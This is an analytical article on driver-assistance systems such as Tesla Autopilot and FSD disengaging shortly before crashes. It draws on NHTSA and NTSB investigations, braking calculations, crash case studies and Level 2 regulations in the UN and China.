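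The study also bears on whether a system could have handed back control sooner. In about 30 percent of the 323 cases that reviewers classed as rapid closing, the video showed a vehicle plainly in the way that was missing from the car's logged signals, appeared in them late, or was inconsistent with them. Wang and Zhou couldn't tell whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was responsible, but a system with no record of the vehicle ahead has no basis for a warning about it.

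### What braking can achieve

A car that would crash in *t* seconds at its current speed *v* has a distance of *vt* left. If it brakes at a constant rate *a*, its speed at impact, *u*, is given by *u*² = *v*² − 2*avt*. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so braking removes a fraction 2*at*/*v* of it before impact. The table applies this to a car at 65 mph braking at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road.

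| Time to impact when braking starts | Kinetic energy removed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 14% | 60 mph |
| 0.5 s | 27% | 56 mph |
| 0.75 s | 41% | 50 mph |
| 1.0 s | 54% | 44 mph |
| 1.5 s | 81% | 28 mph |
| 1.85 s | 100% | 0 mph |

One second before impact is far too late to stop, but braking immediately can still remove more than half of the crash's energy. A driver who needs a second or more to react removes none of it. A driver who reacts in 0.87 seconds, like the participants braking for the red stop sign, would remove only 7 percent and hit at about 63 mph. A driver who takes 2.25 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.8 g would have to start reacting about 4.1 seconds away from the truck to stop short of it.

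Brakes take time to reach full force. Wang and Zhou's model of driver braking includes a 0.3-second lag in the car's response. With that lag, a car that starts braking one second from impact hits at about 51 mph, having lost 39 percent of its kinetic energy. Drivers may also brake more gently than 0.8 g. In the rapid-closing cases, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², about a third of a g, although those drivers often had a moving vehicle in front and may not have needed to brake harder.

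Steering could do more in principle. A car that accelerates sideways at 0.5 g for a full second moves about 2.5 metres, roughly enough to clear a truck straight ahead, but in half a second it moves only 0.6 metres. A car's computer might manage such a swerve if the next lane is empty, but a driver who has just looked up almost certainly can't.

In the last second, the car's own braking matters far more than handing control back to the driver. Emergency braking can keep working after it cancels driver assistance, in which case the abort need not make the crash worse. But emergency braking intervened in only about half of NHTSA's sixteen crashes. In the others, the effect of the abort depends on what Autopilot would have done if it had stayed on. If it hadn't detected the obstacle, it would have held its speed, so switching off made the crash no worse. But if it had detected the obstacle and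 was about to brake, switching off prevented the most useful action still possible. NHTSA didn't publish the brake and speed traces that would show which happened.

### Why a Level 2 system has no fallback duty

SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses "fallback" to mean the response when a driving system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. The user or the system must then either continue driving or bring the car to a state where the risk of a crash is low, usually a stop. A Level 4 system must do this without help. At Level 3, the user may look away from the road but must take over on request. *Study on Test Method for Takeover Time of L3 Automatic Vehicles* (2020) explains that the system therefore has to send its request early enough for the person to respond.

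At Level 2 the driver is the fallback and stays responsible while the system is on, so switching it off technically doesn't transfer any responsibility. The system doesn't have to give several seconds' notice or find a safe place to stop, because the driver is already watching the road and deciding when to intervene.

Takeover experiments mostly measure people whom the researchers have allowed, or even told, to do something other than drive. Autopilot drivers have no such permission, and a driver who was watching the road would have seen the emergency vehicles seconds before the system switched off. The late abort would then matter little, because the driver should already have been dealing with the emergency. This defence is stronger than the one critics usually attack.

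There is evidence that Level 2 drivers often do what this defence expects of them. Wang and Zhou modelled how people braked after taking over, then looked for moments when the assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than their model of human braking predicted. They measured this as excess "looming", the closing speed divided by the gap. For each extra 0.01 per second of it, the odds of a disengagement within the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher. Drivers do seem to notice when the car is leaving its braking late. (Adding excess looming improved the researchers' predictions only slightly, and people who record their drives with openpilot may be more attentive than most.)

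Carmakers know that some drivers won't be watching. The Level 2 participants in Zhang's collection were responsible for monitoring the road and still took 2.14 seconds on average to take over. The drivers in NHTSA's crashes seemed to satisfy Tesla's monitoring without watching the road. Engineers have to design for inattention their company can foresee, just as they design seat belts for people who never intended to crash. J3016 classifies the driver's role but doesn't establish that a design is safe.

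This reply is convincing, but it applies mostly to the seconds before the abort. Better monitoring of the driver's eyes, an earlier warning or earlier braking would have helped in those crashes. Keeping Autopilot on for another 0.8 seconds would have helped only if it had braked or steered away.

Sensor range also limits how early a system can warn the driver. Zhu told his interviewer that giving drivers ten seconds at motorway speeds would be difficult, because above 100 km/h the system would have to identify an obstacle 300 to 400 metres away. An engineer at a carmaker told Yicai that only high-end lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, reaches 300 metres, and that its range falls to about 150 metres at night or in extreme weather. At 120 km/h, a car covers 150 metres in 4.5 seconds. A driver who starts braking after 2.25 seconds, at 0.8 g, can just stop within that distance.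 A ten-second warning may be unrealistic, but a warning could still come well over one second before a crash.

### Rules that ask for more

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, a system that has begun an emergency manoeuvre may end it only if the imminent risk of collision has passed or the driver has deactivated the system. Software that ended the manoeuvre half a second before impact with no input from the driver would break this rule. But the regulation doesn't apply to Level 2 systems, and the United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations.

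UN Regulation 171, on "driver control assistance systems", applies to Level 2. According to 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the UN's vehicle-regulation forum issued it in March 2024 and completed a first revision in March 2025. It covers what the systems must do, how they interact with drivers, how they respond to faults, how they are tested and how cars already in use are monitored.

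China has written its own mandatory standard for Level 2, GB 47955—2026. Regulators approved it on 27 June 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The industry ministry says it is consistent with Regulation 171 on the core technical points but covers matters such as driver monitoring in more detail and adds track tests.

A September 2025 draft, 工业和信息化部's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), shows the ministry's thinking on late switch-offs. The ministry issued another draft for comment in April 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026), so the approved wording may differ. The clauses below apply to the most capable of the three types of system the September draft covers, those that can follow a navigation route.

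The draft requires engineers to design the system to cope with reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers. The car must also remain controllable when the system fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions, and the design must allow for the driver's reaction time so that the driver can intervene safely at any moment. This would make something close to the reply to the J3016 defence a legal requirement. Given how long people take to react, a system that exits 0.8 seconds before a collision because it has reached its limits would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

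Other clauses require the system to switch off in good time when the conditions for using it no longer hold. Until it does, it must be able to detect and respond to what is around the car. After a fault, it must end its assistance safely, for example by reducing it gradually. It may never suppress or interrupt emergency braking already under way.

The draft also includes collision tests in which the system must be active and the car must avoid crashing or, in one group of tests, at least slow to a safe impact speed. A carmaker couldn't pass these tests by having the system switch itself off as the obstacle approaches. It is less clear whether a system that cancels itself when AEB fires, as Autopilot does, would pass, because the ministry also allows the system to work with other systems in the car to avoid a collision.

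One clause gives some support to Tesla's cancellation rule. If emergency braking brings the car to a standstill, the system must not resume control of the car's speed until the driver does something. The ministry evidently also worries that cars could drive off by themselves after an emergency stop.

The draft also requires a "risk mitigation function", which stops the car if the driver keeps ignoring alerts to pay attention. This resembles the fallback that J3016 doesn't require at Level 2. When the car stops in its own lane, the draft limits braking to 4 m/s² unless avoiding a collision requires more. At that rate, a car needs more than seven seconds and about 106 metres to stop from 65 mph. The function could protect a driver who has fallen asleep on an open road, but it couldn't stop the car in time to avoid a parked truck one second ahead.

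A separate mandatory standard in China sets stricter requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems from 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human and have a strategy for reaching a minimal-risk state. IT之家's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施* (2026) reports that Level 3 systems must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

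黄 reported in the same Yicai article that Li Xiang, chief executive of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, criticised instant shut-offs after the crash near Anshun, in which a driver said his system had quit about 10 metres behind a truck. Li said that switching off instantly and leaving the driver to take over complies fully with regulations and satisfies functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with faults. But he said it is the least safe outcome for people, because the driver has to face the danger unprepared.

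Li was promoting his own company's software at the time, so he had a reason to criticise the usual approach, but the admission is still notable from someone who sells these systems. The problem he describes doesn't require any plan to avoid blame, since engineers can follow the rules for a Level 2 system and still produce a handback that no ordinary driver could use. He also claimed that nearly half of driver-assistance crashes happen at the moment of takeover. Yicai gives no source for that figure, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that takeovers cause the crashes, because an emergency can cause both.

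## What individual crash investigations recorded

Federal investigators found that Autopilot was still on at impact in three Tesla crashes from 2018 and 2019 in which neither the driver nor the emergency brakes reacted. The simplest version of the liability-shield reading, that Autopilot always switches off before a crash, is therefore false.

### Crashes in which Autopilot stayed on

| | Culver City, California, January 2018 | Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 |
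|---|---|---|---|
| Struck object | Parked fire truck | Crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier | Truck crossing the highway |
| Speed before impact | Rose from 21 to 31 mph in the last 3 seconds | Rose from 62 to 71 mph in the last 4 seconds | Steady at 69 mph |
| Forward collision warning | 0.49 seconds before impact | None | None |
| Automatic emergency braking | None | None | None |
| Driver braking or evasive steering | None | None | None |
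| No driver force on the wheel | Last 3 minutes 41 seconds | At least the last 5.9 seconds | Last 7.7 seconds |
| Autopilot | Engaged at the collision | Active during the last 10 seconds | Engaged at the collision |

In Culver City, a Model S was following another vehicle in a carpool lane. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its lights flashing. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the vehicle in front changed lanes three to four seconds before the crash. With no vehicle to follow, the cruise control accelerated the Model S towards the 80 mph the driver had set.

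The car detected a stationary object just under seven metres ahead, 0.49 seconds before impact. It warned the driver but didn't brake. Tesla told investigators that automatic emergency braking needed the camera and radar to agree on a target, and that an unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent agreement. Braking at 0.8 g from the moment of detection would have reduced the impact speed from 31 mph to about 21 mph.

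The Mountain View crash killed Mr. Huang, the Model X driver whom Tesla blamed in its 2018 statement. The NTSB found that Autosteer turned the car left into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit lane 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later, the car lost track of the vehicle it had been following and sped up towards its set speed of 75 mph. Its collision-avoidance systems didn't detect the crash cushion it hit, which they weren't designed to detect.

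The log table published for Mountain View has only one row per second, and its last row before impact is at 0.9 seconds. An abort after that wouldn't appear in it. But the speeds suggest that cruise control kept working almost to the end. The car gained 3.15 mph in the second before that last row, and another 2.4 mph before it hit. If it kept accelerating at the first rate until cruise control ended, and then held its speed, cruise control ended about 0.13 seconds before impact at the earliest. (The impact speed comes from a different recorder. If that recorder read 1 mph too high, the figure would be about 0.44 seconds.)

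In Delray Beach, the driver of a Model 3 switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. A truck pulled out across the highway, and the car drove under its trailer without slowing. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla told the agency that its warning and braking systems weren't designed for crossing traffic and that Autopilot's vision system hadn't consistently tracked the truck. The driver got no reminder to hold the wheel because, at 69 mph, the first one would have come only after about 25 seconds.

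In the same report, the NTSB wrote that Tesla's design "permitted disengagement by the driver". Here "disengagement" means the driver no longer paying attention, not Autopilot switching off.

In the Culver City crash, the car identified an obstacle and sounded a collision warning, and Autopilot was still engaged when the car crashed half a second later. This contradicts a narrower claim that a critic could make, that Tesla's software switches itself off whenever it detects that a crash is coming. The Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes can't test that claim, because the cars detected nothing to react to. The Culver City record fits the rule in Tesla's manuals that emergency braking cancels Autopilot but a collision warning doesn't.

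The Culver City car was built in 2014, though, and was running software installed in December 2017, so Tesla could have written a different rule later. NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019) explains that the log came from Tesla because the car had no event data recorder. A carmaker's own data are usually weaker evidence, but this log recorded Autopilot as on at the moment of impact, which Tesla had no obvious reason to invent.

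### What Culver City does to NHTSA's average

The Culver City crash was one of sixteen for which NHTSA reported that Autopilot aborted control, on average, less than one second before impact. But the NTSB found that Autopilot was engaged at the time of the Culver City collision.

The two findings are compatible if NHTSA counted Culver City as zero. The other fifteen intervals could then average up to about 1.07 seconds. NHTSA may also have left the crash out. It reported that the cars had registered hands on the wheel in all eleven crashes for which it had forensic data, but the Culver City car hadn't registered any for nearly four minutes. Culver City therefore seems unlikely to have been among those eleven, so the average may cover fewer than sixteen crashes.

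A third possibility is that Autopilot aborted in the last half-second and the NTSB still described it as engaged, though nothing in the NTSB's account suggests this. If it did happen, it would count against the artifact reading, because the driver did nothing and AEB never activated.

### When staying on makes a crash worse

Autopilot made both California crashes more severe by staying on. The Culver City car more than doubled its kinetic energy in the last three seconds before impact, and the Mountain View car's kinetic energy rose by about 31 percent in the last four seconds. If cruise control had switched off when each car lost the vehicle it was following, the car would have slowed a little instead.

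The software in both cars wrongly treated the lane as clear, so a better rule for switching off wouldn't have helped either driver. Yet this is the kind of error that worries people who defend switching off as a legitimate way to return control to the driver.

### The late abort in Montgomery County

Another of NHTSA's sixteen crashes did end with Autopilot switching off. On 27 February 2021, a Model X hit police vehicles during a traffic stop in Montgomery County, Texas, and injured five officers. The Wall Street Journal obtained dashcam footage and part of the car's log.

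The driver, whom police described as intoxicated, set Autopilot to 64 mph about four minutes after leaving. During the 45-minute trip, the car prompted him 150 times to put his hands on the wheel. He did so each time, and this was enough to satisfy Tesla's monitoring even though he was reportedly drunk. CarExpert's *Watch this Tesla driver ignore Autopilot alerts before crash* wrongly says he ignored the 150 alerts.

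Earlier in the trip, the car had no trouble with ordinary traffic, recognising one vehicle about 120 yards ahead and another at 70 yards. *Watch Tesla Model X On Autopilot Crash* (Kothari, 2023) reports that it then passed several parked emergency vehicles before reaching the police SUV, whose lights were flashing. Experts who reviewed the footage for the Journal thought the lights had blurred the camera image, so the software probably didn't recognise a stopped vehicle.

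The Journal reported that the car recognised something in its path only 2.5 seconds and 37 yards before the crash. Autopilot tried to slow the car and eventually disengaged. The car crashed at 54 mph.

Those numbers are inconsistent. At a steady 54 mph, a car covers 37 yards in 1.4 seconds and 66 yards in 2.5 seconds. If the car was going faster before it braked, the mismatch is larger. Perhaps the 37 yards was the car's estimate of the distance to an object its sensors could barely detect, or perhaps the two figures come from different log entries.

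The Journal also did not say when Autopilot disengaged or what triggered it. Its account implies only that Autopilot disengaged between zero and 2.5 seconds before impact, or between zero and 1.4 seconds if the distance is the correct figure. Both ranges are compatible with NHTSA's average but don't confirm it.

If the 2019 Model X was still doing 64 mph when it recognised the obstacle, it lost 10 mph before impact. The NTSB's Culver City investigators gave 0.5 g as the braking limit of cruise control in a 2014 Model S. If the Model X had the same limit, it could have lost 10 mph in about 0.9 seconds and 27 mph in 2.5 seconds. So if it had 2.5 seconds, it either braked gently throughout or braked hard for only part of that time.

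Disengaging may have ended the braking. If so, the abort did real harm in the Montgomery County crash, because the system had found the obstacle and begun to act on it. Alternatively, AEB may have taken over late and kept braking until impact, with Autopilot cancelling as the manual specifies. At 0.8 g, AEB would have needed less than 0.6 seconds to reduce the speed by 10 mph. The Journal's video doesn't include a speed trace, which could distinguish the two explanations. The speed would level off after the abort in the first and keep falling in the second.

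In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash, and Digital Trends reports that a federal judge upheld the award of about $243 million in February 2026. The jury was dividing fault, so its percentage doesn't show whether Autopilot switched off before impact, or what the log recorded if it did.

### Katy, Texas: engaged and overridden

In the June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, the driver overrode FSD with the accelerator. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he still had FSD (Supervised) engaged at the time of the crash.

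Tesla's manuals don't list pressing the accelerator among the things that cancel FSD, so the system can be engaged while the driver is pressing the pedal. The NTSB's preliminary findings support the local authorities, who had first said FSD was engaged. Engadget reported that the findings contradicted the authorities and described FSD as "disabled", but the NTSB didn't write that FSD was disabled.

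The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight across and into a house. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, put the speed at 73 mph and said the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash. Engadget reported that the driver said he had passed out after switching on FSD. It also reported that nobody had touched the brake in the final minutes.

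The NTSB didn't say when the override began, but it must have been well over a second before impact. If the car started at 30 mph and accelerated at half a g, it would have needed about four seconds to reach 73 mph. Even at twice that rate it would have needed about two.

It is unclear whether FSD was still steering, and the car's path doesn't help settle this. At 70 mph, a car that can corner at 0.9 g needs a turning radius of about 110 metres, so neither a driver nor software could have made a right-angle turn at a residential junction.

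Tesla's statement that the driver had overridden FSD was true, as far as the published data go, but incomplete. It leaves out whether FSD was steering and whether the car's monitoring detected that the driver had lost consciousness, if he had. It also has almost no bearing on the sixteen crashes, because in Katy the driver's foot on a pedal overrode the system's control of speed seconds before impact. A claim that the system wasn't in control can be accurate in one crash and misleading in another, depending on who or what ended its control and how long before the crash.

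NHTSA's reporting rule covers the 30 seconds before a crash, so a report that driver assistance was engaged doesn't establish that it was on at impact. Electrek found that Tesla had reported a fatal 2026 crash in Clute, Texas, with driver assistance "Verified Engaged" and a speed of 104 mph on a street. Tesla's current manual says that Autosteer switches off above 85 mph. If the same limit applied to this car, its system was probably no longer steering at 104 mph. The driver may well have been pressing the accelerator, as in Katy, with the system engaged only earlier in the 30 seconds.

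### Ford's account of a crash in Toledo

Ford has also used its data to respond to a driver who blamed driver assistance. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes an F-150 pickup that sped up on an exit ramp near Toledo, Ohio, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The driver told a court that the cruise control had malfunctioned. His wife, a Ford engineer who was in the passenger seat, told the company that he had tried and failed to turn off BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system.

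Ford later said its data showed the driver had switched off cruise control and fully pressed the accelerator. It also said neither BlueCruise nor cruise control had been active during the last 20 seconds.

If that's correct, the truck travelled about a third of a mile under the driver's control, assuming it was doing around 60 mph. Unlike an abort half a second before impact, 20 seconds gives a driver plenty of time to take over, provided he knows he needs to. But the Journal's account rests on Ford's description of its own log, and the driver and his wife described something else.

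Investigators have complained about this dependence on carmakers for years. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB found that most event data recorders didn't capture whether driver assistance was on, and that no rule required them to. It later investigated two fatal crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es, which it described as operating in partial-automation mode, hit stationary vehicles. Its full report on those crashes again listed the lack of federal data-recording requirements as a safety problem (NTSB, 2026).

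### Two cases from China

In the Anshun crash, a driver using a navigation-based assistance system at 120 km/h on the Shanghai–Kunming expressway said it switched off about 10 metres behind a truck. His account implies a very short interval before the crash, but the evidence is weak. 黄 does not provide a log, the make of car or the truck's speed.

The truck's speed matters a great deal.

| Truck's speed | Time to cover the 10 metres | Braking needed to avoid contact |
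|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 0.3 s | 5.7 g |
| 80 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.63 g |
| 100 km/h | 1.8 s | 0.16 g |

These figures assume that the car brakes at once and the truck holds its speed. The crash was already unavoidable if the truck was parked, but if it was moving at 80 km/h, hard braking at the moment of the abort could just have prevented contact. A human driver would still have been too slow. An average driver, who needs 2.25 seconds to respond in an urgent situation, would have hit the truck in all three cases.

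The distance is a frightened person's estimate, and if it was really 20 metres, every interval doubles. Drivers can be wrong even about simpler things. The Culver City driver told investigators he had set cruise control to 65 mph, but the log showed 80.

Still, if the driver's account is roughly right, the system failed well before it switched off. A car closing on a truck at 40 km/h takes about eight seconds to go from 100 metres away to 10. The driver put his speed at 120 km/h when the system switched off, so the system apparently hadn't slowed the car for the truck in that time. Keeping it on for the last 10 metres would have helped only if it had then detected the truck and braked.

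黄 reports that some people in China, like Tesla's critics, suspected that the system had switched off before the collision to shift the blame to the driver. One commenter wanted systems to exit only after confirming that the driver had taken over, or else to pull over and stop.

黄 also mentions a 2025 motorway crash, probably the Xiaomi SU7 crash that March, without naming the car. The system warned of an obstacle, control passed to the driver about one second later, and the car crashed less than ten seconds after that. The one second runs from warning to takeover, so it isn't an abort interval. 黄 also doesn't make clear whether the system aborted or the driver overrode it by braking or steering. An abort would support the handback or liability-shield reading, whereas an override would mean that the driver had reacted to the warning within about a second.

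### Mark Rober's wall

Unlike these crashes, Mark Rober's drive into a painted wall was planned, and he filmed the dashboard, so viewers could see Autopilot switch off just before impact without relying on a log.

Video can time the switch-off fairly well. At 30 frames a second, each frame covers about 0.03 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph moves about 60 centimetres. But the camera recorded the icon on the screen, which may change slightly after the system does. The video also can't show whether the driver applied a small force to the wheel, or what state the software recorded.

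If Lambert was right that AEB hadn't activated, emergency braking can't explain every late abort. Another possibility is that Rober moved the wheel slightly as he braced for impact.

Repeating the test with another car, such as a Tesla with newer cameras or software, would mostly show whether that car can detect the wall, not why the first car's Autopilot switched off. To find out why, someone would have to repeat the crash with the same hardware and software, keep the driver's hands and feet still, and record the messages on the car's internal network.

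### From one crash to a general claim

A single well-documented crash can disprove a claim about how a system always behaves, as the Culver City crash does. It can also show that something is possible. The Montgomery County crash shows that Autopilot can detect an obstacle, begin to slow the car, and still switch off before impact.

Single cases are much worse at showing how often this happens. If Autopilot switched off late in half of all its crashes, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three crashes picked at random would include no late switch-off. These crashes weren't picked at random, either. The NTSB investigates a small number of crashes from which it hopes to learn something new, and lawsuits and journalists bring out the logs of others. 黄 writes that at least ten incidents like Anshun have happened in recent years, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many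 crashes happened with the system still on.

Tesla's intent is even harder to establish, because a crash log would show automatic emergency braking starting and Autopilot ending whatever the reason for the cancellation rule. Crash investigators don't usually look for that reason, either. The NTSB's rules exclude questions of fault, and in three crashes it investigated, Autopilot hadn't cancelled, so it had no reason to ask Tesla's engineers why Autopilot cancels when it does.

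## What the larger sets of crashes show

NHTSA published only the average time between switch-off and impact for its sixteen crashes, but what the late switch-off means depends on how much that time varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autopilot switched off 0.9 seconds before impact in eight crashes and 0.5 seconds before impact in five, and stayed on until impact in three. The average would be 0.61 seconds. If it instead switched off 0.3 seconds before impact in fifteen crashes and 8 seconds before impact in one, the average would be 0.78 seconds.

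NHTSA's statement would be true in either case. The first set would include three crashes like Culver City, in which Autopilot stayed on until impact. In the second set, fifteen switch-offs at 0.3 seconds would suggest that the same trigger caused nearly every switch-off in the set. The driver with eight seconds' notice would have had time to stop, so that crash would have little to do with the dispute, but it would account for almost two-thirds of the total time that NHTSA averaged.

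The average does rule something out. Intervals can't be negative, so sixteen of them that average less than one second add up to less than sixteen seconds. Eight intervals of two seconds would already reach sixteen. In at least nine of the crashes, then, Autopilot was still on two seconds before impact, and an average driver in an urgent situation needs 2.25 seconds to take over. (If NHTSA averaged only the eleven crashes with forensic data, the same reasoning gives at least six of the eleven.)

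NHTSA also selected these crashes by what the cars hit, so the average does not apply to crashes in which a car drifts into a barrier or slides off a wet road, which turned out to be common.

### The 956 crashes

In April 2024, NHTSA published a much larger review, of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use during or before the crash. For 446 of them, from early 2018 to August 2022, investigators examined camera video, event data recorders and logs. For the other 510, from August 2022 to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, and had video and logs for only some. Where they had neither, they considered what material Tesla said existed and assigned a confidence level to their assessment.

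| Type of crash | Detailed analysis | Supplemental analysis | Total | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver seems to have cancelled Autosteer unknowingly | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little data to judge | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
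| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, excludes 489 of these crashes and bases its conclusions on the other 467. Those were frontal crashes, crashes in which the car lost grip, and crashes in which the driver had cancelled the assistance without realizing it.

NHTSA excluded 81 crashes, seven of them fatal, because it classed them as unrelated or without full Autopilot engagement. Some of these could be late switch-offs, since the agency didn't publish how long Autopilot had to be off before it would exclude a crash. If it had excluded every crash in which Autopilot was off at impact, switching off half a second early would have taken a crash out of the case against Tesla. But it can't have applied that rule to every crash, because it kept 111 in which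 Autosteer had apparently gone off before the car crashed.

### Drivers who reacted in the last second

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed analysis, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In most of these crashes, an attentive driver could have acted well before the final second, whatever Autopilot did in that second.

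NHTSA used recorders and logs to work out how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than one second before the crash or not at all, and in 78 percent the same was true of steering.

NHTSA rightly reads these figures as evidence of inattention. They also matter for the artifact reading, because a driver who brakes or steers firmly ends Autopilot's control. If a driver is looking at a phone when the forward collision warning sounds 1.8 seconds before impact, and she needs 1.2 seconds to look up and hit the brake, Autopilot switches off 0.6 seconds before impact. Other drivers who hear the warning at about the same point will produce similar intervals, so the average will be below one second.

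NHTSA's percentages can't show how often drivers switched Autopilot off by braking in the last second. Its 82 percent, about 111 incidents, combines drivers who never braked with drivers who braked only in the last second. Driver braking could therefore explain anywhere from none of the late switch-offs, if none of these drivers braked, to a great many, if they all did, except where automatic emergency braking had already cancelled Autopilot. NHTSA read the logs, so it presumably knows the split or could find it.

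At most 18 percent of drivers braked a second or more before impact, and at most 22 percent steered that early. Even if no driver did both, at least 60 percent did neither before the final second. Those drivers may have braked or steered in the last second, or not at all.

The remaining 18 percent, about 24 drivers, braked at least one second before the crash. If Autopilot was still on then, braking should have cancelled it at least a second before impact. The claim that Autopilot always switches off in the final second therefore looks wrong, since it appears to have switched off earlier in some crashes, and investigators found it still on at impact in others, such as Culver City.

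### Drivers who switched Autosteer off without noticing

In 55 of the crashes analyzed in detail, the driver appeared to have turned off Autosteer inadvertently while cruise control stayed on. Some drivers applied enough force to the wheel to cancel Autosteer, and the car drifted out of its lane. Others steered intermittently, just enough to change the car's heading, and usually ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first. In 43 of the 55, the crash happened less than five seconds after the override.

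The geometry makes short intervals likely. A car two metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. At 65 mph, a car pointing two degrees off the lane's direction moves sideways at about one metre per second and crosses the line in under a second. At half a degree, it takes a little over three seconds. A driver who thinks the car is steering may not notice the drift in either case, and there is often a barrier just beyond the line.

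So a short gap between switch-off and crash can arise in two ways. When a car is approaching a parked fire engine, the impending collision may trigger the switch-off, for example through emergency braking or a driver's panicked reaction. When a driver overrides Autosteer without realizing it, the switch-off comes first and causes the crash. Both crashes could have the same two-second interval in the logs, but keeping Autosteer on would probably have prevented only the second.

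In the 145 crashes on slippery roads, the cars also tended to leave their lane soon after lane centring ended. Together with the 111 crashes in both analyses in which the driver unknowingly overrode the system, they make up 256 of the 467 crashes that NHTSA kept, or 55 percent. In more than half of the agency's core evidence, then, lane steering seems typically to have ended shortly before the crash for reasons unrelated to blame. However, none of the 256 crashes was fatal, and the public argument is mostly about fatal frontal crashes.

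Tesla still bears some responsibility for these crashes. NHTSA called driver inattention "coupled with the Autopilot system design" the key contributor to the overrides. Saying that the driver had switched off Autosteer would be accurate in all 55 cases, but it would omit the most important fact, that the driver apparently didn't know they had done so.

Tesla now tries to correct accidental switch-offs, which are one trigger for Automatic Collision Evasion, the feature that turns FSD on in an emergency. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) describes such a switch-off as "a small steering nudge that drops FSD at the worst moment". While the feature is steering the car away from danger, light braking doesn't cancel it, and the driver has to turn the wheel firmly to take back control. It works only in cars with the newer HW4 hardware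 whose owners pay for FSD, according to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026).

### What the defect finding rested on

NHTSA's 2024 analysis did not include abort times for any of the 956 crashes, including the sixteen. NHTSA also did not allege that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch off to escape responsibility.

NHTSA found that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for how much the system would do. Autopilot was easy to switch on, worked in many conditions and steered forcefully enough to encourage drivers to trust it. In the closing document, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

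Tesla had already recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla acknowledged that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" and listed drivers failing to recognise that the feature has cancelled as one of the risks. It said it was acting to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

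The remedy was a software update. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks on the driver and eventually suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed them. Tesla described no change to when Autopilot gives up control before a crash. By July 2025, 98.6 percent of the cars had the update, based on figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

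On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and the agency's preliminary tests. It also includes Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

NHTSA never alleged that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off before crashes to evade liability, which is some evidence, though not very strong, that Tesla didn't. Investigators had logs from hundreds of crashes, met Tesla's engineers repeatedly and asked for engineering details of how the system takes and gives up control. If Autopilot had been switching off in a way that no ordinary trigger could explain, they would have had a fair chance of noticing. But the defect they were pursuing was weak supervision of drivers, and they could establish it without asking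 why anyone at Tesla had written a particular rule.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility is the best evidence for sensor failure as a cause. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes. By the time NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026, it covered nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA estimated that 3,203,754 cars were affected and planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

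FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

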